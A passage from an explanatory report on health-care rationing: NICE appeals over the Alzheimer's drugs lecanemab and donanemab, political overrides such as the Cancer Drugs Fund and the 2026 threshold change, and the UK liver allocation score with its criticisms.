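| Arbitrary assumptions about how fast the benefit fades | Dismissed | Not heard |
| Unverified cost of a genetic test | Dismissed | Not heard |

Lilly's complaint about long-term data depended on what happened at the committee's third meeting. Nuha Brookfield, a physician at the company, said she had raised her hand many times to answer the assessors' criticisms and that Lilly had been told not to discuss them. Ross Dent, an associate director at NICE, was not aware that Lilly had asked to speak. The panel accepted Lilly's account and held that the chair had a duty to invite factual corrections.

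The complaint about unpaid care involved much larger sums. Lilly valued unpaid dementia care in the UK at nearly £21 billion a year, about half the total cost of caring for people with dementia. NICE's committee thought it could count only the unpaid care that the NHS or social services would otherwise provide. The appeal panel did not require the committee to include the rest in its main calculation, but found that it should have considered a separate analysis that did, and saw too little evidence that it had.

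The panel mostly deferred to the committee on scientific disputes. Eisai objected that the committee had assumed donanemab's effect would last nine years in all, whereas lecanemab's would start to fade a year after treatment stopped and disappear over the next four. The panel accepted that differences between the trials and in patients' reasons for stopping treatment could justify the different assumptions. It also dismissed a complaint about a genetic test that NHS England priced at £250 and Eisai at £41.10. The test had so little effect on the cost per QALY that the panel did not expect the committee to investigate the price difference.

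### What happened after the appeal

NICE confirmed on 20 March 2026 that it would reconsider both drugs, as Alzheimer Europe's *NICE to reconsider lecanemab and donanemab following successful appeals* (2026) reported. It consulted from 31 March to 28 April on the infusion costs and the criticisms of donanemab's long-term data. In The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NICE opens consultation on previously-rejected Alzheimer's treatments donanemab and lecanemab* (2026), one of the manufacturers said it expected the committee to apply NICE's new, higher threshold.

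The committee met on 8 July instead of 10 June, as it had planned. By the end of July, Eisai had accepted the committee's assumptions as the basis for price talks with NHS England, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Pharmaceutical companies in talks with NICE about access to Alzheimer's drugs* (2026). Lilly had not yet accepted them. Details of the meeting were still unpublished, so outsiders could not tell how far the committee had changed its position on carers or infusion costs. But Eisai evidently thought it had more to gain by negotiating than by continuing to dispute the model.

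In December 2026 pharmaphorum reported that the UK was still re-evaluating lecanemab. Germany had just agreed a price for it, although its drug-assessment committee had ruled in February that the drug had no proven added benefit over standard care. The charity Alzheimer's Research UK had asked the UK government for a fund to pay for dementia drugs while the NHS gathers evidence on them (Dementia Community, *Alzheimer's Research UK calls on the UK Government*, November). The proposed fund was modelled on the Cancer Drugs Fund, which pays for cancer drugs that the NHS does not routinely provide.

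### How often appeals succeed

Appeals succeed fairly often once a panel hears them. *A Review of the NICE Appeals Process* found that 29% of the appraisals NICE published between March 2000 and October 2010 led to a published appeal, and that panels upheld 41% of those appeals. *A Review of the Outcomes of NICE Health Technology Appraisal Appeals* found that panels upheld 21 of the 36 appeals (58%) they considered over roughly the next ten years.

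An appeal can be upheld on a single point, and NICE often still refuses the treatment. Only six of the appeals in the second review ended with NICE recommending the treatment. *The Second Coming of the Nice Appeal Process*, which covers appeals up to December 2020, found that 46% of upheld appeals led to a substantive improvement in the recommendation. These improvements presumably include wider access to drugs that NICE had already approved for some patients.

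These rates come from small numbers. They also don't measure how often NICE makes mistakes, because appellants choose the cases they think they can win and NICE screens out the weakest points before a hearing. Hardly anyone looks for similar mistakes in approvals.

### Going to court

Nobody can appeal against the panel's decision, but consultees can appeal against any parts of the guidance that the committee later revises. After that, they have three months from the final guidance to ask the High Court for permission to seek judicial review. A judge decides whether NICE acted lawfully and fairly, not whether the drug is worth the money.

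A 2008 case about access to NICE's economic model also involved Eisai and an Alzheimer's drug. NICE had restricted donepezil to people with moderate disease, partly because of the model's results. It gave companies a read-only copy of the spreadsheet, so they could not change an assumption and run the model again. Eisai argued that this was unfair and lost in the High Court, but the Court of Appeal ruled that fairness required NICE to release a working version. The judges did not think the extra time and work outweighed the disadvantage to companies that could not test the model properly.

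NICE released the model, consulted again and kept the restriction. It did not recommend donepezil for mild disease until 2011, after a new appraisal. The ruling helped later appellants more than it helped patients who wanted donepezil at the time. A similar standard would be hard for an AI adviser to meet. People who stood to lose from its advice would need to be able to change an assumption and run the system again, not just receive a written explanation of its reasoning.

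### The patients who cannot appeal

Eisai and Lilly had the chance to appeal, as Daniels and Sabin require. But suppose NICE now approves lecanemab at too high a price. The regulations that govern NICE (*Part 2: The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence*) allow "a person aggrieved" by a recommendation to appeal. In ordinary English, that could include a patient whose physiotherapy is cut to help pay for the drug. NICE's own rules allow only consultees to appeal, but relaxing them would hardly help, because the patient would have about three weeks to discover that the approval was going to harm them.

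The health department and the local boards that plan NHS care could appeal on these patients' behalf, as could NHS England in some appraisals, but they seldom challenge approvals. The January hearings suggest how much the lack of such appeals can matter. NHS England had estimated the cost of building facilities, redesigning services and training staff for the new drugs. Dent told the panel that the committee had taken these costs out of both economic models because charging the full amount to either drug would be unfair. He acknowledged that the guidance did not explain this. But if the NHS adopted the drugs, it would still have to pay these costs, leaving less money for other patients. The committee could have split the cost between the drugs or shown the results with and without it. Nobody appealed against the omission, which favored both companies.

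The companies objected when the committee listed increased demand on services among the drugs' possible harms. The committee had taken these harms from comments supporting the refusal, which NICE's staff described as very unusual. Andy Fox, a committee member, told the appeal panel that the committee also had to consider other people whose health would suffer if it made the wrong decision. The panel let the list stand. But Fox was there to defend the committee and could not have appealed if it had erred in the drugs' favor.

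One remedy would be to appoint an independent advocate for the patients who stand to lose services, and to give that advocate the rights of a consultee. The advocate could examine the working model, comment on drafts, and appeal against approvals that depended on implausibly favorable assumptions. Such appeals would fit the existing grounds, since an approval can be as unreasonable as a refusal.

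NICE's threshold does not fully protect these patients, because it is above the best estimates of opportunity cost. Even a perfect threshold would not protect them if the committee got the cost per QALY wrong. Checking that figure would be most of the advocate's job, so the advocate would not just repeat the same argument in every case.

Delay is a more serious problem, because an appeal against an approval would keep a treatment from patients who may have only months to live. Letting the advocate appeal only a few of the most expensive approvals would limit the harm. The advocate would also have no constituents to answer to, and newspapers would criticize an official whose job was to oppose drugs for dying people.

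NICE could instead publish a draft of every expensive approval, with an estimate of the health that other patients would lose, and invite comments before making it final. This wouldn't require a new official. But companies and their trade bodies already dominate NICE's consultations on its methods, and they would have little reason to object to an approval. An advocate paid to look for mistakes seems more likely to find them.

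## When ministers overrule the rationing body

An appeal can only correct a rationing body's mistakes, but politicians can get a drug funded even when the body has fairly judged it to be poor value. They can fund that one treatment and leave the body's methods alone, or they can change the rule it applies to every treatment.

### The Cancer Drugs Fund

In the 2010 election campaign, the Conservatives promised a fund for cancer drugs that doctors wanted to prescribe but the NHS would not pay for. They said British patients were missing out on drugs that other countries provided, and NICE had recently refused kidney cancer drugs. The coalition government set aside £50 million in October 2010 and £200 million a year from the following April.

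Ministers needed no new power for this, because the NHS can pay for a drug that NICE refuses. They gave the fund its own budget and let panels of specialists choose the drugs.

The fund soon overspent. The National Audit Office, which checks public spending for Parliament, reported in 2015 that the fund had supported more than 74,000 patients by that March at a cost of nearly £1 billion, or about £13,000 each. The health department's figure for ordinary NHS spending was £15,000 per QALY, so the average patient would have had to gain almost 0.9 QALY, the equivalent of more than ten months in full health, for the fund to do as much good.

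The drugs probably fell well short of that. *Do patient access schemes for high-cost cancer drugs deliver value to society?* (Aggarwal, Fojo and colleagues, 2017) examined the trials behind the 47 drug uses the fund covered in January 2015. Only 18 were supported by a trial in which patients lived significantly longer, with a median gain of 3.1 months. NICE had already refused 26 of the 47 as poor value. The fund had cost £1.27 billion by the 2016 reform, and Aggarwal and colleagues concluded that it had not delivered meaningful value to patients or society.

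A drug may have helped patients even if its trial showed no survival benefit. The trial may have ended too early to show a difference, patients in the comparison group may have switched to the new drug, or the drug may have relieved symptoms without prolonging life. Aggarwal and colleagues partly allowed for this by scoring the drugs on two scales that societies of cancer doctors had designed to measure worthwhile benefit. On the American scale 23 of the 47 uses passed, and on the European scale only 9 did. Records of how the fund's own patients fared would have helped settle this, but the National Audit Office found that the government lacked the data to judge.

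The fund also weakened NICE's bargaining position. A company whose drug NICE refused could still sell it to the NHS through the fund, so the company had less reason to cut the price. Since July 2016, NICE has appraised all new cancer drugs, and the fund mainly provides temporary funding for promising ones.

### New Zealand's year of Herceptin

PHARMAC, the agency that chooses New Zealand's publicly funded medicines, works within a fixed budget. In 2007 it agreed to fund nine weeks of trastuzumab (Herceptin) for women with one type of early breast cancer, instead of the year standard in other rich countries. A small Finnish trial had found good results with nine weeks. PHARMAC expected the short course to cost about NZ$6 million a year, compared with NZ$20 million or more for the long one. A group of patients went to court, and in 2008 a judge ruled that PHARMAC had not consulted properly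 before refusing the longer course. After consulting and reconsidering, PHARMAC refused it again.

In that year's election campaign, the National Party promised a full year of treatment, arguing that New Zealand women should get what women elsewhere were getting. It won in November and announced the funding within weeks. The new government left PHARMAC's decision in place and had the Ministry of Health pay for the longer course directly.

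Unusually, later trials tested the medical case for this override. The SOLD trial, which PHARMAC helped fund, compared nine weeks of treatment with a full year in more than 2,000 women (Joensuu et al., 2018). After five years, 90.5% of the women given the full year were alive and free of cancer, compared with 88.0% of those given nine weeks. So the politicians may have given about one woman in 40 a better result. But PERSEPHONE, a British trial, found that six months worked about as well as twelve (Earl et al., 2019), so more than half of the extra treatment may have achieved very little. Neither trial could measure what other New Zealanders went without to fund the longer course.

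Cancer drugs became an election issue again in 2023, when National promised NZ$280 million over four years for 13 named treatments. The new government's first budget, in May 2024, left them out. After an outcry from patients, ministers announced NZ$604 million in June for up to 54 medicines, including up to 26 for cancer. This time the money went to PHARMAC, which chose the medicines and could replace some of the original 13 with treatments it thought were as good or better. That was a considerable improvement on 2008, because politicians decided how much to spend, PHARMAC could still compare one drug with another, and people with other diseases got a share.

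### The 2026 threshold direction

On 1 December 2025 the UK and US governments announced a deal in which the US would charge no tariffs on British pharmaceutical exports for three years and the UK would spend more on new medicines. As part of it, British ministers agreed to change the rule NICE applies, raising its threshold from £20,000–£30,000 to £25,000–£35,000 per QALY.

Until then only NICE's board could change the threshold, and it had to justify any change by its effects on health and social care. The Department of Health and Social Care's *NICE cost effectiveness threshold regulations* (2025) argues that ministers should also be able to consider trade, investment and economic growth, and that an elected government should decide how much public money goes to medicines. The case for keeping the old range was not strong, since NICE had adopted it in 2004 to reflect its committees' past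 decisions, as a compromise between affordability and access. Samantha Roberts, NICE's chief executive, accepted that in a tax-funded health service the government should decide the level of spending.

Most respondents to the government's consultation disliked the plan. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Changes to NICE regulations* (2026) reports 203 responses. Some 57% disagreed that the new power should be limited to the standard threshold, but they included both people who wanted ministers to have no such power and companies that wanted it to go further. Respondents more clearly opposed the government's proposal that NICE should not have to consult on changes that followed from a ministerial direction, with 76% disagreeing, including 60 of the 76 organizations.

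The government went ahead anyway. It replied that the threshold was a matter of public policy, and that NICE could not meaningfully consult on a number ministers had decided. NICE may still consult on how to put the number into practice, and ministers cannot tell it what to recommend about a particular drug.

Parliament had little influence. The UK Parliament's *National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (Amendment) Regulations 2026 Work package* (2026) records that the regulations took effect on 24 March. A week earlier, a House of Lords committee had complained that the government's explanation was insufficient, and in April a joint committee of both houses reported an "unusual or unexpected use" of the underlying power. Members of both houses tabled motions against the regulations, but these lapsed when the session ended. The new threshold was already in force when the government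 published the full text of the US deal, which BMJ Group's *The UK government must publish a detailed impact assessment* dates to just before the Easter weekend. Just Treatment (2026), a patients' group, announced in June that it was taking the government to court over the new power.

### What the higher threshold buys

NICE expected the change to let it recommend three to five more medicines, or new uses of medicines, each year. James Murray (2026), the health secretary, told a parliamentary committee in July that NICE had already approved nine that it would probably have refused before, including treatments for a brain tumor, Duchenne muscular dystrophy and a rare stomach cancer. Some of the nine may have come from a backlog, because NICE had paused appraisals that the new threshold might affect. In November the industry estimated that 15,000 patients a year could benefit (Marshall, 2026,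 *15,000 patients per year could benefit from higher NICE thresholds, manufacturers say*).

The NHS may also pay more for drugs that NICE would have approved anyway. If a drug gives each patient 0.5 QALY, the most that NICE will normally accept in extra cost rises from £15,000 to £17,500, although the drug works no better. Companies seem to price close to the limit, as Naci and colleagues found a median cost of £30,000 per QALY for the cancer drugs in their study. Murray points out that companies cannot resubmit drugs that NICE has already approved just to get a higher price, so the rise affects only new appraisals.

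### What the NHS pays for a QALY at the margin

Whether the change improves health overall depends on the opportunity cost, and estimates of that vary. Claxton and colleagues estimated it at £12,936 per QALY in 2015. Zamora and Towse list estimates from £5,000 to £18,317 for years between 2003 and 2013. ABPI's *Why the government must urgently raise the NICE cost-effectiveness threshold* explains that the health department's £15,000 figure is the 2015 estimate raised to allow for uncertainty and to reflect 2016 prices.

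The ABPI argues that inflation had roughly halved the value of the old £30,000 limit since 1999. Vallejo-Torres, Edney and colleagues (2026), in *Politicised Changes to the NICE Threshold Risk Making Cost-Effectiveness Analysis Performative*, reply that a threshold based on opportunity cost does not simply track inflation, because it also depends on which services managers cut and how much patients need those services. Even if the department's £15,000 had risen with general inflation since 2016, it would be about £20,000, still below the bottom of the new range.

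These estimates are averages. The loss will be smaller than average if managers respond to a new drug by cutting their least useful services, and probably larger if they cut hip replacements and hernia repairs. At £15,000 per QALY, other patients lose two QALYs for each one provided by a drug at the old upper limit, and about 2.3 for each one provided by a drug at the new limit.

### The dispute over excess deaths

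Vallejo-Torres and colleagues cite an estimate that spending an extra £1 billion a year on new medicines would cause around 4,500 deaths and deprive other patients of nearly 120,000 QALYs. This implies that the NHS produces a QALY for about £8,300. At the department's figure of £15,000 per QALY, the loss would be about 67,000 QALYs.

A much larger figure received more attention. *Health costs of the UK-US trade deal on pharmaceuticals* (Cross, Claxton and Hill, July 2026) estimated that the deal would cost the NHS in England £44.7 billion by 2036 and lead to 229,000 excess deaths. The estimate covers the whole deal, not just the threshold. The UK also agreed to reduce the rebates that companies pay on medicines and to raise spending on new medicines from 0.3% to at least 0.6% of national income.

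Murray rejected the estimate. He argued that spending on new medicines would have grown even without the deal, so blaming the deal for all of the increase is misleading. He also said that future budgets might cover the cost without cuts to other services. His department expects the deal to cost about £1 billion in England over the current spending period and gives no figure for later years.

*Will the UK–US pharmaceuticals deal really cause 229,000 excess deaths?* is a more detailed reply. It argues that Cross and colleagues leave out the health gains from the extra medicines and the steep fall in drug prices when patents expire. It then applies a similar method to recent pay rises for resident doctors in England and gets 110,000 to 130,000 deaths, which it presents as an absurd result.

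The missing benefits and the assumption that spending would have stayed at 0.3% are serious weaknesses, so nobody should treat 229,000 as a forecast. The comparison with doctors' pay is less damaging than it looks. Pay rises take money from other care, and a government would benefit from knowing how much health it gives up by agreeing to them. Murray's point about future budgets is also weak, because the NHS could spend any extra Treasury money on something better than higher drug prices. The Nuffield Trust (2025), a health think tank, made much the same argument when the deal became public.

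The best defense of the deal is that it brought benefits other than health. Murray says that companies had paused or withdrawn nearly £2 billion of investment before the deal and have committed over £1 billion since, including £300 million from AstraZeneca. Cross and colleagues reply that a US Supreme Court ruling has since cut the threatened tariff from 100% to 10%. They put British medical exports to the US at £5 billion a year, so a 10% tariff would be about £500 million a year. They expect the deal to cost the NHS £1.3 billion in 2028 alone. This comparison suggests that ministers paid a high price, although it leaves out investment that might have gone abroad, and ministers made the deal before the ruling.

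The government gave its reasons for overruling NICE, as a duty to explain rejected advice would require, but it did not say how much health it expected other patients to lose. When it took the power, its impact assessment gave no estimate because only a later direction would have an effect. It then kept its assessment of the deal private. Murray says that publishing the full modeling would weaken the government in negotiations and that long-range figures are too uncertain to help. Both critics and defenders of the deal want the assessment published. In September the chairs of six parliamentary committees asked the National Audit Office to examine the deal's value for money (Bone, 2026, *Parliamentary committees ask National Audit Office to look at UK–US pharmaceuticals deal*).

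### Overriding a case and changing a rule

New Zealand's politicians overrode a single decision when they paid for the longer course of Herceptin, while British ministers changed a general rule when they raised NICE's threshold. The Cancer Drugs Fund was in between, because it left the threshold alone but exempted cancer from it.

The best democratic argument for both the fund and the year of Herceptin is that they were election promises. Voters knew who would benefit and could punish the politicians if they disapproved. The members of a rationing body have no special authority to say what a few more months are worth to a dying patient. However, people who vote for a party don't necessarily support every promise it makes. Linley and Hughes (2013), in *Societal views on NICE, cancer drugs fund and value-based pricing criteria*, surveyed 4,118 British adults and found that they did not support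 special funding for cancer drugs. They did favor extra priority for severe disease, which would include many cancers but also many other conditions.

The democratic argument for letting ministers change the threshold is that it helps determine how much of the health budget goes to medicines, which is a political question. OHE's *NICE's new cost-effectiveness threshold* suggests that elected ministers arguably should set it, but says they still lack a proper process for reviewing the evidence first. Limiting ministers to a general threshold also makes favoritism harder, because they cannot make an exception for one drug whose patients have run a good campaign. The Royal College of General Practitioners wanted to keep that protection: Hayter (2025), in *Changes to NICE regulations*, accepted a power over the threshold but opposed any power over individual appraisals.

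This seems the better division of work, provided that ministers say how much health they expect patients to lose from the change. But a bad rule can do far more damage than a bad exception. The longer course of Herceptin cost New Zealand tens of millions of dollars a year at most, and trials could later test whether it worked. The British threshold affects every new drug that NICE appraises, and no trial will reveal its effect on patients elsewhere. Ministers have also tied it to a trade agreement, so it may be hard to lower again, much as Oregon could not move its funding line once federal officials had fixed it.

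Officials would face the same choice with an AI adviser. They could reject a single recommendation or change how much weight the system gives to jobs compared with health. Changing the weight would be more consistent, but it could alter thousands of recommendations at once, and few people outside the government might notice.

### Visible patients and unseen ones

All three overrides favored visible patients, such as the women who went to court over Herceptin, at the expense of unseen ones. The Cancer Drugs Fund paid only for drugs, so it did nothing for cancer patients who needed surgery or radiotherapy, or for people with heart disease.

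Changing a general rule did not remove this bias. Murray's letter defends the higher threshold by describing patients who will gain, including children as young as 12 with a brain tumor, but treats the losses as dependent on future budgets. Vallejo-Torres and colleagues call these losses "diffuse, invisible and politically silent".

Ministers may lower the threshold as well as raise it, so the new power could in principle help the patients who lose out from a higher threshold. But a health secretary who lowered it would face protests from people waiting for a drug and from the drug companies. The companies can threaten to cancel specific laboratories, and in 2025 the US government backed them.

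## The algorithm that allocates donor livers in the United Kingdom

Ministers who dislike a refusal by NICE can spend more and fund the drug. They cannot end a shortage of donor livers the same way, because the supply depends mostly on how many people die in circumstances that allow donation. NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ donation in the UK, counted 781 patients on the liver transplant list in its annual report for 2024/25, and giving a liver to one of them means the others cannot have it.

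Since 20 March 2018, the National Liver Offering Scheme has used the Transplant Benefit Score to decide who gets the first offer of many donor livers. The score comes from a statistical model, not a language model, and is always the same for the same facts about a patient and a donor. It is still a useful comparison for an AI adviser because its predictions about individual people lead directly to offers, which doctors can refuse but not redirect.

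### From regional lists to a national ranking

Before 2018, each transplant center had first call on livers from its own area and usually chose its sickest suitable patient. Now, when a liver becomes available from a donor who has died after a brain injury, NHS Blood and Transplant ranks adults from all seven UK centers and offers it by name to the patient ranked first. *The new National Liver Offering Scheme*, the agency's presentation for hospital staff, gives fairer access across the country as one reason for the change.

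Some patients bypass the ranking. People whose livers have suddenly failed come first, as do some children and people who need several organs. Patients with "variant syndromes", a group of less common reasons for a transplant, have a separate list ordered by waiting time. A random draw sends that list 10% of the livers that remain after the patients who come first, up from 3% at launch.

The scheme also leaves out livers from donors whose hearts have stopped. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), these livers are about twice as likely to fail after the transplant. The local center gets the first offer, and its doctors choose the patient.

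When the algorithm selects a patient, the surgeon has 45 minutes to accept or decline the liver for that patient. Surgeons often decline. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, a monitoring report from October 2025, records that one patient received 34 offers. After several refusals, or five hours, the agency offers the liver to centers instead of named patients. Surgeons therefore exercise real judgment about whether a liver suits the selected patient, but nobody asks them whether someone else on the list should have had it.

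### How the score works

The scheme's designers considered three goals, which the British Liver Trust, a patients' charity, sets out in a guide for the public. A scheme based on need offers the liver to the person likely to die soonest without it. One based on utility offers it to the person likely to live longest after the transplant. One based on benefit offers it to the person whose life the transplant would extend most. The designers chose benefit, and the score measures it like this:

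**score = expected time alive in the next five years with this liver − expected time alive in the next five years without a transplant**

The algorithm calculates the score from two sets of predictions. The designers fitted the first to the records of 4,519 people who joined the waiting list between 2006 and 2012, and the second to those of 2,925 people who had transplants in those years. In both cases they modeled patients with liver cancer separately. Each prediction is a survival curve, which starts at 100% and shows the chance of still being alive over time. The area under the curve over five years is the average time a patient can expect to live during that period, and the score is the area between the two curves.

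At launch, the calculation used 21 facts about the patient and 7 about the donor, including the patient's age, blood tests and type of liver disease, the size and number of any tumors, and the donor's age and cause of death. The current version uses 16 facts about the patient and 6 about the donor. Because the calculation includes facts about the donor, a patient's score changes with each liver.

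To choose between the goals, the designers simulated 2013 on a computer, with 1,287 patients and 629 donors, and compared the results under each rule.

| Rule | Died or became too ill for a transplant | Expected years of life, all patients |
|---|---|---|
| Arrangements at the time | 93 | 4,581 |
| Need | 48 | 5,187 |
| Utility | 95 | 4,779 |
| Benefit | 48 | 5,262 |

The agency forecast that the scheme could save 45 lives a year, which is the difference between the first row and the last. Ranking by need would have saved just as many. Ranking by benefit gave 75 more years of life than ranking by need, in total across 1,287 patients. That is about 1.4%, a slim margin for a simulation that rests on predictions.

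### What the five-year limit leaves out

Suppose a liver would suit either of two patients. The table uses invented figures, and its lower half shows what would happen if the score counted the patients' whole lives.

| | 30-year-old | 62-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| Years alive in the next five, with the liver | 4.8 | 4.0 |
| Years alive in the next five, without it | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| **Score** | **1.3** | **2.5** |
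| Years of life left, with the liver | 30 | 12 |
| Years of life left, without it | 6 | 2 |
| **Gain over a lifetime** | **24** | **10** |

*An illustration. The real score is in days.*

The 62-year-old gets the liver, although the 30-year-old would gain more than twice as many years from it. The score covers only the first five years, and nearly all of the younger patient's gain comes after that. Under NICE's usual discounting, a healthy year six years from now still counts as 0.81 of a year.

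The designers set the limit because they lacked longer-term data, as patients' groups acknowledge. A thirty-year forecast from records that began in 2006 would have been mostly guesswork. But the years beyond the limit still have value, even though the designers couldn't measure them.

Removing the limit would not be neutral either, because counting whole lifetimes would push many older patients down the list, and more of them would die waiting. A short limit favors people in danger now over people with more to gain later. Plenty of people would defend that, but it is a value judgement, which is not apparent from the word "benefit". Checking the forecasts would not reveal it either, because the ranking would depend on where the counting stopped even if every forecast were accurate.

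### Deaths on the waiting list

In 2024 the designers published an evaluation of the first two years. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (Allen, Taylor and colleagues) compared national records from before and after the change. The agency had used the score to offer 68% of livers from donors after brain death. Deaths on the waiting list fell, and patients survived longer after joining it. Both differences were statistically significant (p<0.0001 and p=0.005). Survival after the transplant did not get worse, although sending livers to sicker patients might have led to more deaths after surgery.

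The longer record is less clear. Before the scheme, 10% to 11% of adults died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. NHS Blood and Transplant reports that the annual figure has since ranged from 6% to 12%. The two-year figure was 12% to 14% before the scheme and has been 9% to 14% since. Outcomes have therefore been much better than before in the best years, but not in the worst. The pandemic probably explains some of this, since the agency suspended offers to named patients for over three months in 2020 and four centers temporarily stopped adult transplants the following winter.

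A comparison of before and after can't show how much of the early improvement came from the score, because national sharing began on the same day and might have reduced deaths under almost any sensible ranking. The designers' simulation suggests that a ranking by need would have done as well as the score. There is therefore fairly good evidence that the new scheme worked better than the old one, but little evidence on whether benefit was a better goal than need.

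### Implausible scores for people with cancer

In March 2023, surgeons and liver specialists Gordon-Walker, Stutchfield and colleagues published a test of the score in *The Lancet*. Their paper, *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, reported that patients with both liver cancer and chronic liver disease were 1.58 times as likely (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 2.06) to leave the waiting list through death or deterioration as patients with chronic liver disease alone.

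To find out why, they simulated patients with chronic liver disease and calculated their scores with and without cancer. Adding cancer made an offer less likely. The model predicted that cancer would improve these patients' survival without a transplant by a factor of about 2.1 for a small tumor and 1.5 for a large one.

Many cancer patients probably join the list because of the tumor, while their livers still work reasonably well. They would then survive longer on the list than people whose livers are failing, so a model fitted to their records would treat cancer as a good sign, even though no doctor believes that a tumor protects the liver. Such a model may predict well enough for a typical cancer patient, but it fails badly for someone who has both cancer and a failing liver.

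The critics found this because they could recalculate the score after changing one fact about a patient, much as outsiders had done with Oregon's first formula. Average results would not have revealed it, because deaths across the whole waiting list could fall while one group did worse.

The agency already knew there might be a problem. In November 2019 its Liver Advisory Group, which sets the policy, created a working unit to examine the effect of updating the model. An NHS Blood and Transplant paper on that work mentions named offers to groups such as liver cancer patients. New estimates took effect nearly three years later, on 4 October 2022. Until then, the score had relied on data from patients who joined the list in 2012 or earlier.

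The argument continued in *The Lancet* that July. Prasad, Hakeem and colleagues (2023) responded to the criticism in *UK liver transplantation allocation algorithm*, and Stutchfield, Attia and colleagues (2023) replied in the same issue under the same title. One of those responding, Varuna Aluvihare, also worked on the designers' evaluation. In that evaluation, the designers argue that the scheme met its objectives and that they investigate signs that it may disadvantage some patients. Both points are fair, but the first is about the whole list, and the value of the second depends on how quickly anyone acts on the findings.

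### Why older patients score higher

In 2024 several of the same critics examined how age affects the scores. They took the records of 1,808 people with chronic liver disease who had attended Edinburgh's transplant unit and were ill enough to qualify for the list, added synthetic data where the records were insufficient, and calculated the patients' scores. They then compared patients aged 25 to 49 with those aged 60 or over.

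| Median | Aged 25 to 49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of liver disease (UKELD, the standard UK measure) | 56 | 56 |
| Predicted survival without a transplant | 861 days | 263 days |
| Predicted survival with a transplant | 1,573 days | 1,599 days |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

Older patients scored nearly twice as high as younger ones, although their livers were no worse. Some could score high enough to be likely to get an offer while they were still too well to meet the usual minimum for joining the list (a UKELD of 49). Many younger patients did not score that high until they were desperately ill, with a UKELD above 60. The equivalent American and Eurotransplant measures did not rank patients by age.

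The five-year limit is part of the reason. With a new liver, both groups come close to the maximum of 1,826 days, so the limit hides most of the difference in how long they survive afterwards. The ranking then depends almost entirely on predicted survival without a transplant. A score meant to measure benefit therefore comes close to measuring need, which would also explain why the two rules performed so similarly in the designers' simulation.

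The rest of the effect comes from the forecast itself. A 65-year-old is probably less likely to survive liver failure than a 35-year-old with the same test results, but it is harder to believe that the older patient will die in a third of the time. The critics suspect that short follow-up and biases in the waiting-list data distorted the estimates. One possible bias is that the records contain few very ill patients who went without a transplant, because centers used to give livers to their sickest patients.

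The result has a reasonable defense. The scheme moved livers from younger to older patients, and death rates on the list evened out across the age groups. If everyone on the list should face a similar risk of dying before a liver arrives, the scheme did what it should. Better data could settle one part of the argument over age, whether the model underestimates the danger to younger patients, but not the other, whether a patient's sixth year after a transplant should count.

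### What patients wanted changed

In *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, the newsletter AI Snake Oil, which is critical of many uses of AI, describes the case of Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis and other genetic conditions. She found out about the score by accident. Her liver doctors knew little about it, and when she asked the health service to explain it, she was repeatedly told she wouldn't understand. She eventually found a web calculator built by Ewen Harrison, one of the surgeons who had criticized the score. She also learned that her doctors could not override the score and she could not appeal against it.

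Seven patient organizations made a joint statement in April 2025, while the agency was reviewing the scheme. PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025) accepts that fewer people had died waiting. It asks the agency to have the calculation peer reviewed, explain it openly, reconsider the weight given to age and the five-year limit, and take account of quality of life.

The score measures only time alive, so a year of constant itching or repeated infections counts the same as a year in good health. Some patients with bile duct diseases can live for years with these symptoms. One, who had waited more than three years, wrote, "I wasn't living; I was existing." Others reported suicidal thoughts.

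Weighting years by their quality, as NICE does, could make a large difference. Suppose both patients in the earlier illustration have a quality of life of 0.4 while they wait and 0.8 after a transplant. The 30-year-old's gain becomes (4.8 × 0.8) − (3.5 × 0.4) = 2.44 QALYs, and the 62-year-old's becomes (4.0 × 0.8) − (1.5 × 0.4) = 2.6. The 62-year-old's lead almost disappears, because the younger patient would live much longer with a poor quality of life without the transplant.

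The charities concede that quality of life is hard to compare across liver diseases. Measuring it also depends on what patients report, and patients would have a reason to exaggerate if they knew that a worse answer would bring a liver sooner. Blood test results are harder to distort. But leaving quality of life out is also a judgement, because the score then gives no weight to the suffering of people who survive a long wait.

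### How the scheme has been corrected

The agency planned from the start to monitor the scheme through a committee that would include a surgeon, a liver physician, a lay member and a patients' representative. Its statisticians follow patients from the day they join the list, so their regular published reports include people who never get a liver.

The reports openly describe mistakes. On 11 September 2019, an update to the kidney and pancreas schemes introduced an untested change to the liver scheme, which affected how many named patients appeared in the rankings. Staff removed the change eight days later.

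On 23 May 2023, after discussion in the monitoring committee, the agency stopped using inpatient status to score patients without cancer. The factor was statistically significant in the updated model, so the committee evidently did not think statistical fit was enough reason to keep it. However, the table of factors in the 2025 policy still lists inpatient status, with no note that it does not affect most patients' scores. This would mislead a patient who used the policy to work out their position.

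Other corrections have been slow. PSC Support's *NLOS*, a response to a draft of the formal review in September 2025, cites the review's finding that changes agreed more than five years earlier had still not been made. The charity represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a bile duct disease often diagnosed in relatively young adults. It wants doctors to keep control of livers from donors whose hearts have stopped until a fairer score is in place, because that control has let doctors help patients who wait a long time under the national ranking.

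The draft review recommended replacing much of the design. According to PSC Support, its proposals included:

- a score based on need, with measures of quality of life and more clinical factors than UKELD
- an end to using age as an unadjusted factor
- a single system for cancer, variant syndromes and other liver disease, with standard extra points for some diagnoses
- a tool for calculating priority scores
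- a way for patients to appeal against their priority

Judging by the designers' own simulation, returning to allocation by need would sacrifice little, and it would be easier to explain. People would still argue over values, because the agency would have to decide how many extra points to give for a diagnosis and how to weigh a miserable wait against a higher risk of death.

The agency had begun to act on the review by the end of 2025 but had not yet replaced the score. In November, NHS Blood and Transplant's *Summary from Statistics and Clinical Research* (2025) reported that the agency's statisticians were examining what effects the recommendations would have. Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford, who heads the agency's statistical work on donation and transplantation, would lead the next phase. Rowe co-wrote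 the *Lancet* paper that exposed the cancer problem and had served on the working unit that examined the update. Choosing a leading critic to help lead the next phase is unusual, and is probably the most encouraging sign that the agency took the criticism seriously.

### The National Appeals Panel

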